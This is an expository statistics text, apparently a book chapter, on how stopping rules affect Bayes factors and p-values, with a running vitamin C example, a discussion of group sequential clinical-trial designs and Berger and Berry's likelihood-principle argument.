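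Discarding results causes a less obvious problem. *Stopping rules and the likelihood function* (Lindsey, 1997) gives an example in which a researcher reports three trials, with one success and two failures. With a uniform prior, BF10 is 0.67. But the researcher's rule was to run a fourth trial and leave it out if it was a failure. A report of only three trials therefore means the fourth failed, and the Bayes factor for one success and three failures is 0.80.

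The cancellation fails here because, given the first three results, the probability of reporting only those three is 1 − θ. This probability is 0.5 under H0 and averages 0.6 under H1 after one success and two failures. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.6/0.5 gives the correct 0.80. Lindsey contrasts this with a similar rule, under which the researcher stops if the third trial is a failure and otherwise runs one more. That rule is harmless because it uses only results that the researcher already has and will report. Researchers may look at the data to decide when to stop, but they have to report everything they looked at.

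### Calibration under any stopping rule

A sceptic who accepts the cancellation proof can still worry that a Bayes factor of 3 becomes too easy to get if investigators keep going until they reach it. Among the trials that report a 3, H1 might then be true less than three times as often as H0.

To see why this doesn't happen, take all the sequences of results on which a given rule could end the study, and pick out those with a Bayes factor of exactly c. By the definition of the Bayes factor, each such sequence y has P(y | H1) = c × P(y | H0). Adding them up gives

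$$P(BF_{10}=c \mid H_1) = \sum_y P(y \mid H_1) = c\sum_y P(y \mid H_0) = c\,P(BF_{10}=c \mid H_0)$$

The stopping rule determines which sequences of data can end a study with a Bayes factor of c. Each of those sequences is c times as probable under H1 as under H0, so their total probability is also c times as large under H1. If the two hypotheses are equally common to begin with, H1 will therefore be true c times as often as H0 among the studies that end at c.

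In a shorter version of the vitamin C trial, for example, the investigator checks BF10 after every pair, stops once it reaches 3, and gives up after 8 pairs. BF10 can reach 3 in only two ways. The first four pairs can all agree, in either direction, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.2. This happens 12.5% of the time under H0 and 40% under H1, and 40/12.5 is 3.2. Otherwise, one of the first four pairs can disagree with the other three and the next four can all agree with the majority, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.56. This happens 3.1% of the time under H0 and 11.1% under H1, and the ratio is again 3.56.

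| Plan | BF10 of 3 or more if H0 is true | BF10 of 3 or more if H1 is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always test 8 pairs | 7.0% | 44.4% | 6.3 |
| Stop at 3, or after 8 pairs | 15.6% | 51.1% | 3.3 |

Optional stopping more than doubles the chance of a Bayes factor of at least 3 when vitamin C does nothing, but each Bayes factor is still calibrated. The ratios in the last column differ because the investigator who stops at 3 never gets far past it, while the one who always tests 8 pairs sometimes sees all 8 agree, which gives a Bayes factor of 28.4. Readers need to know the sampling plan if they learn only that the result was "above 3", but not if they learn the exact value.

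### Rouder's simulation

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated calibration by simulation. He first compared an effect size of zero (H0) with one of 0.4 (H1), running 20,000 simulated experiments under each. With a fixed sample of 10 observations, he looked at the experiments whose odds were close to 3.5 to 1 in favour of H0, a BF10 of about 0.28. Of these, 3,072 came from H0 and 858 from H1, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which matches the stated odds within simulation error.

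He then let each experiment stop as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or at 25 observations. About 58% reached 10 to 1. The Bayes factors now clustered around the two thresholds, but the ratio of H1 experiments to H0 experiments at each value still matched the Bayes factor. It also matched when he used p-values to decide when to stop. When he stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, about 11.5% of the experiments with no effect reached significance, more than twice the nominal 5%.

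For a composite H1, Rouder drew a new effect size from the prior for every experiment, and calibration held again. De Heide and Grünwald repeated this simulation and got the same result, but they also showed that calibration can fail if the effect size is fixed at a single value. The proof averages over the prior, so its practical meaning depends on whether the prior resembles the effects that researchers study.

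### A limit on misleading evidence

Calibration compares two frequencies but doesn't limit either. A regulator may want to know how often a worthless treatment will produce a large Bayes factor if its promoters can stop collecting data whenever they like. This question has an easy answer if H0 is a simple hypothesis.

Start with a fixed sample size. If H0 is true, the expected Bayes factor is

$$E_{H_0}[BF_{10}] = \sum_x P(x \mid H_0)\,\frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_0)} = \sum_x P(x \mid H_1) = 1$$

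because the probabilities of all possible data sets under H1 add up to 1. *Markov's inequality* says that a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be k or more with probability at most 1/k. If the Bayes factor were at least 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. Sanborn and Hills compare this to a budget: there is one unit to spend on Bayes factors, and large ones are expensive.

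Someone who checks after every observation has many chances to find a large value, so the argument needs another step. Under H0, the Bayes factor behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. At 3.06, the next vitamin C pair will take it to 4.51 or 1.61. These are equally probable if H0 is true, and their average is 3.06. The same holds at every point for any simple H0, because

$$\sum_x p(x \mid \text{past}, H_0)\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{past}, H_1)}{p(x \mid \text{past}, H_0)} = 1$$

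so the factor contributed by the next observation always averages 1. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*.

Now suppose the researcher stops when the Bayes factor first reaches k or, failing that, after N observations. Stopping freezes the Bayes factor, and a frozen value also has an expected next value equal to itself, so the expected Bayes factor at the end of the study is still 1. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of having reached k to 1/k. This limit is the same for every N, however large, so it also applies to a researcher who never gives up:

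$$P(BF_{10} \ge k \text{ at some } n \mid H_0) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

This is an instance of *Ville's inequality*. If a hypothesis is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The actual chance is often well below the limit. In the eight-pair trial, the chance of reaching 3 was 15.6%, compared with a limit of 33%. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote that 99 researchers out of 100 will never reach odds of about 100 to 1 against a true hypothesis, "no matter how many data you, or your children after you, may collect".

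When H0 is composite, meaning it has unknown parameters, the limit holds on average over the prior for those parameters, but not necessarily for each possible value. To make it hold for every value, a researcher has to choose a prior that guarantees this or use a related statistic, the e-value.

### Why persistence pays less

The limit is easier to understand with a specific test. Suppose the observations are normally distributed with a variance of 1. H0 says that their mean is zero, and H1 gives the mean a standard normal prior, as in Rouder's composite test. Let z be the sample mean divided by its standard error, so that z = √n x̄. The formula that de Heide and Grünwald give for this test then becomes

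$$BF_{10} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,z^2}{2(n+1)}\right)$$

A z of 1.96 is just significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test with a fixed sample size. The Bayes factor for the same z gets smaller as the sample grows:

| Observations | BF10 when z = 1.96 | z needed for BF10 = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.73 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 3.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 3.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 3.90 |

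With 10,000 observations, a z of 1.96 means a sample mean of only 0.02. H1 spreads its probability over means from roughly −2 to 2, so it assigns very little to values this close to zero. The data are about 15 times more probable under H0 than under H1.

If H0 is true, z has a standard normal distribution at every sample size, but it keeps fluctuating as data accumulate. A researcher who keeps checking will eventually see it pass 1.96 or any other fixed value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, its largest swings grow only like √(2 ln ln n), which is 2.1 at 10,000 observations. The z needed for a Bayes factor of 20 grows faster, roughly like √(ln n + 6), so the gap between it and those swings keeps widening.

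The fair-game argument also applies partway through a study. If the Bayes factor is currently b and H0 is true, the chance that it will ever reach k is at most b/k. The vitamin C investigator, at 3.06, would then have at most about a 15% chance of ever reaching 20. For a researcher at 0.07 after 10,000 observations, the chance would be at most about 0.3%. Wagenmakers and Gronau write in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* that a researcher waiting for evidence for a false alternative will probably wait in vain.

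This largely answers a question that a reader asked in the comments on Etz's blog post about Rouder's simulation. If Bayes factors keep their meaning under any stopping rule, a researcher could apparently sample until p falls below 0.05 and then report only the Bayes factor. Etz replied that the longer the researcher has to sample to reach significance, the worse the Bayes factor will be at that point.

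### The 2014 dispute

Rouder was responding to two papers that questioned whether Bayes factors can handle optional stopping. In the first, Erica Yu and colleagues asked 314 researchers to manage simulated experiments, and more than half let low or high p-values determine when they stopped. The team then simulated researchers who checked a two-group experiment after every 10 participants per group, up to 100, and stopped when the Bayes factor or the p-value crossed a threshold. Their Bayes factors were distributed very differently from those of researchers with fixed samples. Yu's team concluded that Bayes factors calculated afterwards from such data "are not interpretable".

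Their simulations don't support that conclusion. Each one fixed the true effect size and counted how often Bayes factors of different sizes occurred. Those frequencies depend on the stopping rule, as they did in the eight-pair trial, but this is compatible with perfect calibration. Testing calibration requires taking all the experiments with a particular Bayes factor and counting how many came from each hypothesis. Rouder made this point in reply, and Etz explains that the two approaches take different things as given, either the Bayes factor a researcher has observed or a truth the researcher doesn't know.

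Sanborn and Hills made a more careful argument in the second paper. They accepted that the Bayes factor has the same value and interpretation under any stopping rule, but objected to the 1/k limit, which Bayesians had often quoted as a general reassurance. The limit holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true and the true one is simple. They argued that psychologists can rarely count on either condition.

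One example compares two hypotheses about a coin, that its probability of heads is 0.75 and that it is 0.25, when neither is true. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor for the first hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides it by 3, so a lead of three heads or three tails gives a Bayes factor of 27 for the hypothesis it favours. If the coin is fair, the lead drifts back and forth without limit, and an experimenter who prefers either hypothesis is certain to reach 10 to 1 in its favour eventually. Even if the probability of heads is 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, the chance that tails will ever lead by three is (0.45/0.55)³, or 55%. When the probability is 0.75, that chance is only 3.7%, which is within the 10% limit that applies when one of the hypotheses is true.

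Between 20 and 200 flips of a fair coin were enough for the experimenter to reach 100 to 1 for the preferred hypothesis more than half the time. Sanborn and Hills found the same in a simulated memory experiment, where the true rate of forgetting was midway between two standard formulas.

Rouder answered that when both models are badly wrong, the odds between them contain no useful information, whatever the stopping rule. This is a fair point about interpretation, but it does little to protect a reader who sees odds of 100 to 1 and can't tell that both models are wrong.

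In Sanborn and Hills's other case, H1 is true but the effect is small. One example uses the same test as the vitamin C trial. When θ was 1/2, the limit held, as it must. When θ was 0.55, H1 was correct, but an experimenter who could test up to 200 times was more likely to reach 10 to 1 when trying to support H0 than when trying to support H1. With samples of 20 to 200, more than a third of experiments produced evidence of 3 to 1 for a false H0 for some values of θ as high as 0.7.

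A small effect looks like no effect until the sample is large, so the Bayes factor tends to favour H0 at first and H1 later. Someone who prefers H0 can stop before it switches. But strong evidence for H0 builds up slowly. In the vitamin C test, seven preferences in a row give a BF10 of 16, but BF10 can't fall to 1/10 until there are 156 pairs, and then only if the preferences are evenly split.

These results don't contradict calibration. Sanborn and Hills prove that the limit applies to a true composite hypothesis on average, if effects occur as often as its prior implies. Under a uniform prior, values of θ near 0.55 are uncommon, and the many larger effects rarely produce evidence for H0, so the average stays within the limit. Whether this average is reassuring depends on the question. A therapy that helps 55% of the time instead of 50% may not be worth having, so mistaking it for a useless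 one does little harm. But, as Sanborn and Hills point out, evidence that people can predict the future would matter even if they did so in only one trial in a billion.

Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014), who wrote the two critical papers between them, responded jointly in *Reply to Rouder (2014)*. They call the claim that Bayes factors become uninterpretable "clearly an overstatement", but maintain that researchers should still care how often convincing Bayes factors occur. One of their reasons is that most scientists think in terms of error rates and will distrust results that conflict with them. Only one of Yu's 314 respondents reported using Bayesian methods. Scientists' distrust is a reason for tact more than a fault in the Bayes factor, and this reason would weaken as researchers learned the method.

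Their other reason, incentives, is harder to dismiss. Journals reward strong evidence. If researchers came to believe that optional stopping was always safe, some would look for situations where strong evidence is easy to get, and later studies would refute many of their results. Sanborn and Hills describe an experimenter who knows from pilot work that an effect is small, tests it against a broad prior, and stops when the evidence favours H0. Readers who share the broad prior would be misled even if they knew the stopping rule.

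Calibration does not protect against this, because it assumes that effects occur as often as the prior implies, and this experimenter has deliberately picked one that is unusual under the prior. The best defence Sanborn and Hills suggest is for reviewers to ask for the Bayes factor under a range of priors. A narrower prior under H1 makes it harder to manufacture evidence for H0, but researchers then need more data to support H0 when it is true.

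## How a p-value depends on the sampling plan

Calculating a p-value takes three steps, and the first depends on the sampling plan:

1. List every outcome the plan could have produced, with its probability under H0.
2. Rank the outcomes by how far they depart from H0.
3. Add up the probabilities of the observed outcome and of every outcome that ranks at least as high.

Berger and Berry compare significance testing to proof by contradiction. A mathematician refutes a hypothesis by deriving a consequence known to be false, while a statistician accepts weaker evidence, an observation that would be improbable if the hypothesis were true.

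### Two plans for the same 17 pairs

Suppose first that the vitamin C investigator had decided to test exactly 17 pairs. The possible outcomes are the totals from 0 to 17, and the natural ranking is by distance from an even split. These are the totals in favour of vitamin C that depart from H0 at least as much as 13 to 4:

| Vitamin C better | Placebo better | Possible orders | Probability under H0 |
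|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 2,380 | 0.01816 |
| 14 | 3 | 680 | 0.00519 |
| 15 | 2 | 136 | 0.00104 |
| 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.00013 |
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Total | | 3,214 | 0.0245 |

A split of 4 to 13 would have been just as surprising, so the calculation doubles the total:

$$p = \frac{2 \times 3{,}214}{131{,}072} = 0.049$$

Doubling the one-sided p-value is a decision about how to rank results by extremeness. Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, gives the example of a 60 to 40 split between two treatments. The p-value is 0.029 if only results in one direction count as extreme and 0.057 if results in either direction do. He calls the choice largely a matter of convention. For the vitamin C data, the one-sided value is 0.0245.

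Now suppose the investigator had planned to continue until each treatment had done better in at least 4 pairs, and the placebo did better for the fourth time in the seventeenth pair. Under this plan, the number of pairs varies, with a minimum of 8. The trailing treatment always finishes with exactly 4, so a longer trial means a more lopsided split. The outcomes at least as extreme as the observed one are therefore all the trials that need 17 pairs or more.

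There are infinitely many of these, but a shortcut avoids adding them one by one. A trial needs at least 17 pairs exactly when one of the treatments has 3 or fewer preferences after 16. For the placebo, this happens in 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 of the 65,536 possible orders, and for vitamin C in another 697. Therefore

$$p = \frac{2 \times 697}{65{,}536} = 0.021$$

In this example, the p-values differ only because the 13-to-4 split itself has a different probability under each plan. The usual explanation is that the plans have different extreme outcomes that never happened, such as 14 to 3 under one and 14 to 4 under the other, but here the outcomes more extreme than 13 to 4 have the same total probability under both plans, 0.0127. With the number of pairs fixed at 17, a 13-to-4 split can occur in 2,380 orders. Under the other plan, it can occur only in the 560 orders that end with the fourth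 preference for the placebo, because in the other 1,820 the investigator would have stopped sooner. Counting those 1,820 orders and their mirror images adds 0.028 to the p-value under the fixed plan.

The Bayes factor is the same under both plans, because the number of orders cancels:

$$\frac{2{,}380/42{,}840}{2{,}380/131{,}072} = \frac{560/42{,}840}{560/131{,}072} = 3.06$$

### A second stage that never happened

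Berger and Berry also consider a two-stage plan. The investigator tests 17 pairs and rejects H0 if the split is 13 to 4 or more lopsided, in either direction. Otherwise the investigator tests another 27 pairs, making 44, and rejects H0 if either treatment does better in at least 29. If the first stage gives a 13 to 4 split, the trial ends there. Berger and Berry nevertheless calculate a p-value of 0.085, because they treat every result that would have led to rejection at either stage as at least as extreme as the one observed. They add that the p-value could be close to 1 if the investigator had contemplated many more stages.

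The p-value of 0.085 depends on how results are ranked as well as on the sampling plan. Once a trial can end at different sample sizes, it is not obvious whether 13 out of 17 is more or less extreme than 30 out of 44. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides on clinical trials, lists four possible rankings and prefers the *stagewise* one, which treats any trial that crossed the boundary at an earlier look as more extreme than every trial that ended later. No second-stage result is then more extreme than 13 out of 17 at the first stage, so the p-value is 0.049 whether or not the investigator planned a second stage.

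This weakens Berger and Berry's example, since a frequentist can keep unused future looks from affecting the p-value. But the plan's overall type I error rate is still 8.5%, and the stagewise ranking accounts for this in the second-stage p-values. Each one includes the 0.049 from the first stage, which leaves less than 0.001 before it passes 0.05. An investigator who wants a useful second stage has to make the first one stricter.

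### When the plan is unknown or abandoned

Someone who watched the whole vitamin C trial might still not know why it ended after 17 pairs. Berger and Berry point out that if the investigator died after reporting the data but before reporting the design, nobody could calculate the p-value. The same problem arises when investigators depart from their plan, as in Berger and Berry's example of an athlete's foot trial that stops because the first 30 patients have lost their toenails. A sensible protocol would not have listed that outcome or ranked it against others.

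Most analysts treat the final sample size as if the researcher had fixed it in advance. This is reasonable when the trial ended for reasons unconnected with the results. For example, if the grant ran out after 17 pairs, regardless of the results, a frequentist can treat 17 as fixed because the timing gives no information about θ. Treating the sample size as fixed is much less reasonable when the investigator stopped because the results looked convincing, since the investigator would have continued after a weaker result, and nobody knows for how long.

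Stated plans can also be misleading. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) describes a survey of 40 cancer trials. The investigators had specified the number of patients in advance in 34 of them, but 33 had analysed the results while the trial was in progress. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. An analyst who relied on the protocols would have calculated p-values for plans that many of these investigators did not intend to follow rigidly.

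### Repeated looks

The most common departure from a fixed plan is to test the data several times, stopping if the result is significant. Suppose the vitamin C investigator calculates the ordinary two-sided p-value after every pair, stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less, and gives up after 17 pairs. The first five pairs can't lead to a rejection, because even five unanimous pairs have a p-value of 0.0625. Six unanimous pairs have a p-value of 0.031, so the trial stops there. Otherwise, the investigator can first reject H0 at 9 pairs (8 to 1), 12 pairs (10 to 2), 15 pairs (12 to 3) or 17 pairs (13 to 4). If vitamin C does nothing, the chances of first rejecting H0 at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 17 pairs are 3.1%, 2.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% and 1.6%. They add up to 9.7%, about twice the 4.9% chance of rejecting H0 with a single test after 17 pairs.

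Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated rates like this in 1969 for several kinds of data. The University of Washington slides give the figures for a test at the 5% level:

| Number of looks | Type I error rate, equally spaced looks | Type I error rate, nearly independent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

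A second look less than doubles the error rate, because the second test reuses the data from the first. If H0 is true and the first test comes close to rejecting it, the second probably will too, so many of the false alarms overlap. In the last column, the looks come after 10 and 10,000 observations, so the first 10 barely affect the second test, and the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

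The false-positive rate keeps rising with more looks. By Pocock's figures, it is 37% after 100 equally spaced looks and 53% after 1,000. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and found false positives in 37.6% of the runs.

With no limit on the number of looks, a researcher is certain to reject a true H0 eventually. If the looks are spaced so that each sample is a thousand times as large as the last, the tests are nearly independent. Each has about a 5% chance of rejecting a true H0, so the chance that none of the first k tests rejects it is about 0.95ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Someone who tests after every observation performs all of these tests and many more, so they are also certain to reject H0 eventually.

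The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact size of the largest swings in z, the sample mean in units of its standard error. For independent observations with a true mean of zero and a finite variance, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{|z_n|}{\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}} = 1$$

The swings therefore have no upper limit, but they grow very slowly. The denominator passes 1.96 at about 920 observations but doesn't reach 3 until about 10³⁹. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, tests in an appendix whether the result matters for finite samples by simulating continuous monitoring of up to 10,000 observations. It concludes that the inflation is a serious practical problem long before the error rate gets near 100%.

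### Why p-values from successive batches don't multiply

Unlike Bayes factors, p-values from successive batches cannot generally be multiplied to get the value for all the data. In the vitamin C data, the two-sided p-value is 0.109 for the first batch, which split 8 to 2, and 0.453 for the second, which split 5 to 2. Their product, 0.0496, happens to be close to the p-value of 0.049 for all 17 pairs.

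That is a coincidence. Multiplying p-values gives a smaller number even when no batch contains any evidence. Five batches with a p-value of 0.5 each are unremarkable, but the product of their p-values is about 0.03.

The product of the two independent p-values, 0.109 and 0.453, is the probability under H0 that the first is at most 0.109 and the second at most 0.453. But a p-value for the two batches together has to include every result at least as extreme as the observed one. If we rank results by the product of their p-values, a pair such as 0.01 and 0.9 is more extreme than the observed pair, but multiplying 0.109 by 0.453 leaves it out because 0.9 is larger than 0.453.

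R. A. Fisher's combination method puts them back. If v is the product of m p-values, the combined p-value is

$$p = v\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{(-\ln v)^k}{k!}$$

This is the same as comparing −2 ln v with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For two batches the formula reduces to v(1 − ln v), so a product of 0.05 has a combined p-value of 0.20. The five p-values of 0.5 have a combined p-value of 0.73. The vitamin C batches have a combined p-value of 0.20. This is much higher than the pooled value of 0.049, partly because two-sided p-values don't show that both batches favoured vitamin C.

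Fisher's formula requires that the p-values be independent and that each be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under H0. Separate batches can satisfy the first condition, but repeated tests of accumulating data can't, because the tests share observations. The second condition holds exactly only for continuous measurements. Seven pairs, for example, can produce only four two-sided p-values (0.016, 0.125, 0.453 and 1), so the method is somewhat too cautious for small batches of preferences.

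The researcher must also have fixed the number of batches in advance. Bather (1987), in *Stopping rules and observed significance levels*, imagines an investigator who has run four experiments, with one-sided p-values of 0.04, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.05. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.00131. The investigator then admits to continuing until the evidence seemed strong enough. Bather shows that, without a stopping rule, the smallest p-value an analyst could justify using a sequential likelihood ratio test is 0.00458, about three and a half times as large. This is only a lower bound, because an analyst who chose other alternative hypotheses to rank the outcomes could justify any value between 0.00458 and 1. The bound is still more useful than no answer, and here even the bound is compatible with fairly strong evidence.

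The problem also arises with just two experiments, in a form most researchers would consider innocent. Suppose a researcher publishes the first experiment if its p-value is at most 0.05, and otherwise runs a second and combines the two by Fisher's method. If H0 is true, the researcher rejects it after the first experiment 5% of the time and after combining the two another 2.6% of the time, for a total of 7.6%.

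### Group sequential tests

Frequentists can still analyse the data before a study ends. Doctors running a trial can't ethically ignore accumulating evidence that one treatment is killing people, and statisticians have known since the 1940s how to design tests with several opportunities to stop. Clinical trials usually use a *group sequential test*, in which a committee analyses the data after each group of patients and uses a stricter threshold than 0.05.

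McPherson made the idea accessible to doctors in 1974 with a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe its two simple tables, which show how repeated testing raises the error rate and how to correct for it. A researcher who plans ten looks at the data can keep the overall error rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.0107 at each look.

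Stuart Pocock developed this approach of using the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold should start out very strict and relax as data accumulate. Their critical value at look i is proportional to 1/√i, which amounts to requiring the same total difference at every look. For five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, the critical values of z are:

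| Look | Pocock: critical z | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien-Fleming: critical z | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.634 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.281 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.040 | 0.041 |

Pocock illustrates his rule with data from a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, supposing that the investigators had planned five analyses. The difference in response rates was not significant at any of the first four. At the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a z of 2.06 and a p-value of 0.039. This is above his threshold of 0.0158, and he calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

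Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, published a year later, 2.06 would have been significant, because the critical value at the fifth look is 2.040. It would also have been significant if the investigators had planned a single analysis. The O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock rules have the same overall error rate, but by the fifth look Pocock's has already used much of it on early looks that turned out not to matter. An investigator who, after seeing the data, picked whichever rule gave the better answer would lose the 5% guarantee.

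*Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* notes that a final p-value below 0.05 may be insufficient after several looks, even though the same data would have been sufficient after one. Many researchers find this hard to accept. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is easier to accept because its last threshold is close to the conventional one, which is one reason for its popularity. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

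The two rules also differ in how many patients they require. Pocock calculates that for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the expected difference, five looks under his rule raise the maximum number of patients by 21%. But the average number falls by 31% if the difference is as large as expected, because most such trials stop early. In an example from the University of Washington, each group needs 165 patients without monitoring, 168 with four looks under a rule of the O'Brien-Fleming type, and 195 with four looks under one of the Pocock type.

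### Alpha spending

Both rules assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, and committees rarely meet on such a schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method, *alpha spending*. Alpha is the total type I error rate that the researcher is willing to accept. Instead of a list of thresholds, the researcher specifies in advance a function that says how much of alpha the trial may have used by the time it has collected a given fraction t of its planned information. The function starts at 0 and reaches alpha when t is 1. A popular choice, which closely imitates the O'Brien-Fleming rule, is

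$$\alpha^*(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.2414}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right]$$

for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

The University of Washington slides apply this to a trial that will end after 200 deaths. The committee first meets after 58 deaths, so t is 0.29 and the function allows a cumulative error rate of 0.00003, which requires a z of at least 4.00. The next meeting comes after 110 deaths, when t is 0.55 and the cumulative allowance is 0.0025. The software sets the critical value at 2.81, which brings the total chance of a false rejection at either meeting to 0.0025. At the end, when the allowance is the full 0.025, the critical value is 1.97. Nobody had to know the number or timing of the meetings in advance.

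The timing must still not depend on the results. If a committee sees a promising trend and calls an extra meeting a month later, it violates this assumption of the calculation, even if it enters the correct t.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which used a spending function, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Many doctors were so sure the drugs saved lives that they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. By April 1989 there had been 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, 35 of them among patients taking the drugs. The 48 events were 16% of the number then expected by the end of the trial, and at that point the spending function set the boundary for harm at a z of −2.97. The observed z of −3.22 crossed the boundary, so the investigators discontinued two of the three drugs.

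A trial tends to cross a boundary for early stopping when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the usual estimate is too large and the usual p-value too small. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook, simulates trials with ten looks at the data under Pocock's rule and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. Corrections exist, but the chapter reports that researchers rarely use them.

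### Why frequentists put the plan into the calculation

In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, an interview about his career, Armitage (2013) explains that frequentists use sequential plans to control the chances of claiming a difference between equal treatments and of missing a real one. The usual formulas for these chances apply to a single analysis, so they are wrong for a researcher who analyses the data continuously.

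On this view, a p-value describes a procedure, which includes the rule for when to stop. Testing 17 pairs once and rejecting H0 at 13 to 4 rejects a true H0 4.9% of the time. Testing after every pair and rejecting H0 at the first p-value of 0.05 or less raises that rate to 9.7%. Both procedures can end with the same 13 to 4 result. An investigator who followed the second but reported the first one's error rate would misstate how often the method rejects a true H0, even if every observation in the report was accurate. Patra and Jha make the general point that a method's guarantees hold only for the design it was built for.

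Frequentist testing therefore allows researchers to check their data early and stop because of what they see, as long as the calculation accounts for their plan for doing so. Some newer p-values remain valid at any stopping time, but they too require more evidence than a single test would, to allow for repeated looks. Critics such as Berger and Berry accept that the error rates depend on the plan, but deny that this should affect how 13 preferences for vitamin C and 4 for the placebo are interpreted as evidence about vitamin C.

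## Should the reason for stopping count as evidence? Berger, Berry and the likelihood principle

In 1988 the Bayesian statisticians James Berger and Donald Berry published two papers together, arguing that once the data are in, the reason an experiment stopped is no further evidence about the hypotheses. They wrote "Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity", the source of the vitamin C experiment, for the general readers of *American Scientist*, and "The Relevance of Stopping Rules in Statistical Inference" for other statisticians. *American Scientist* printed a letter in reply to the first, *Being subjective about data* (1988), that autumn. Their frequentist opponents hold that the evidence in a result depends partly on how often the method behind it would mislead.

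### Whose thoughts should count?

Berger and Berry argue that a p-value, despite its reputation for objectivity, depends on the investigator's intentions, including intentions about data that nobody ever collected. Someone who watched the whole vitamin C trial would have seen the same events whether the investigator's plan made the p-value 0.049 or 0.021. Berger and Berry consider this subjectivity doubly dangerous because few researchers realise it is there, and because it comes from the person who ran the experiment instead of the person who has to interpret it.

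Clinical trials make the problem worse because the data arrive over months or years. A sensible investigator watches for early success, side effects or poor work at one of the sites, but standard methods allow this only in ways specified in advance. According to Berger and Berry, merely looking at the data with the possible intention of ending the trial, switching treatments or dropping a site changes the p-value. They accept that the definition of a p-value requires the calculation to include intentions, but they object to using p-values as a measure of evidence for that reason. As Bayesians, they condone stopping when the results look conclusive, but warn that investigators who do so can no longer use p-values or confidence intervals.

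Berger and Berry also admit that the Bayesian answer depends on a subjective input. Their posterior probability for H0 was 0.41 or 0.21, depending on how effective the reader thought vitamin C could be. They say that no analysis can remove this dependence, but that readers can see the input and choose it for themselves.

The gap between a probability of at least 0.21 and a p-value of 0.049 does little to show that stopping rules are irrelevant. The 0.049 comes from the plan with exactly 17 pairs, so the gap would exist even if every researcher fixed the sample size in advance. Berger and Berry trace both the gap and the p-value's dependence on the stopping rule to the use of results that did not occur. But someone could agree that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence and still want to know why the experiment stopped.

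### From likelihoods to stopping rules

The second 1988 paper states the *stopping rule principle*. According to Sprenger's *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials* (2009), the principle says that all the information a sequential experiment provides about θ is contained in the probability of the observed data as a function of θ, so the stopping rule adds no information. Sprenger limits the principle to noninformative stopping rules.

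It follows from a broader claim, the *likelihood principle*. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, say that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function for the data obtained. Two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions for the same parameter therefore carry the same evidence about it, even if they come from different experiments.

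Fletcher (2023) derives the stopping rule principle in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* by splitting the likelihood function into the probability of the results and the probability of stopping when the experiment did. The cancellation proof for Bayes factors uses the same split. Under a noninformative rule, the second factor does not depend on θ, so changing the rule only multiplies the likelihood function by a constant. The likelihood principle then implies that the evidence is the same.

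For the vitamin C trial, the likelihood is 2,380 θ¹³(1 − θ)⁴ if the investigator planned on 17 pairs, and 560 θ¹³(1 − θ)⁴ if the investigator planned to continue until each treatment had done better in at least 4 pairs. The first is 4.25 times the second at every value of θ.

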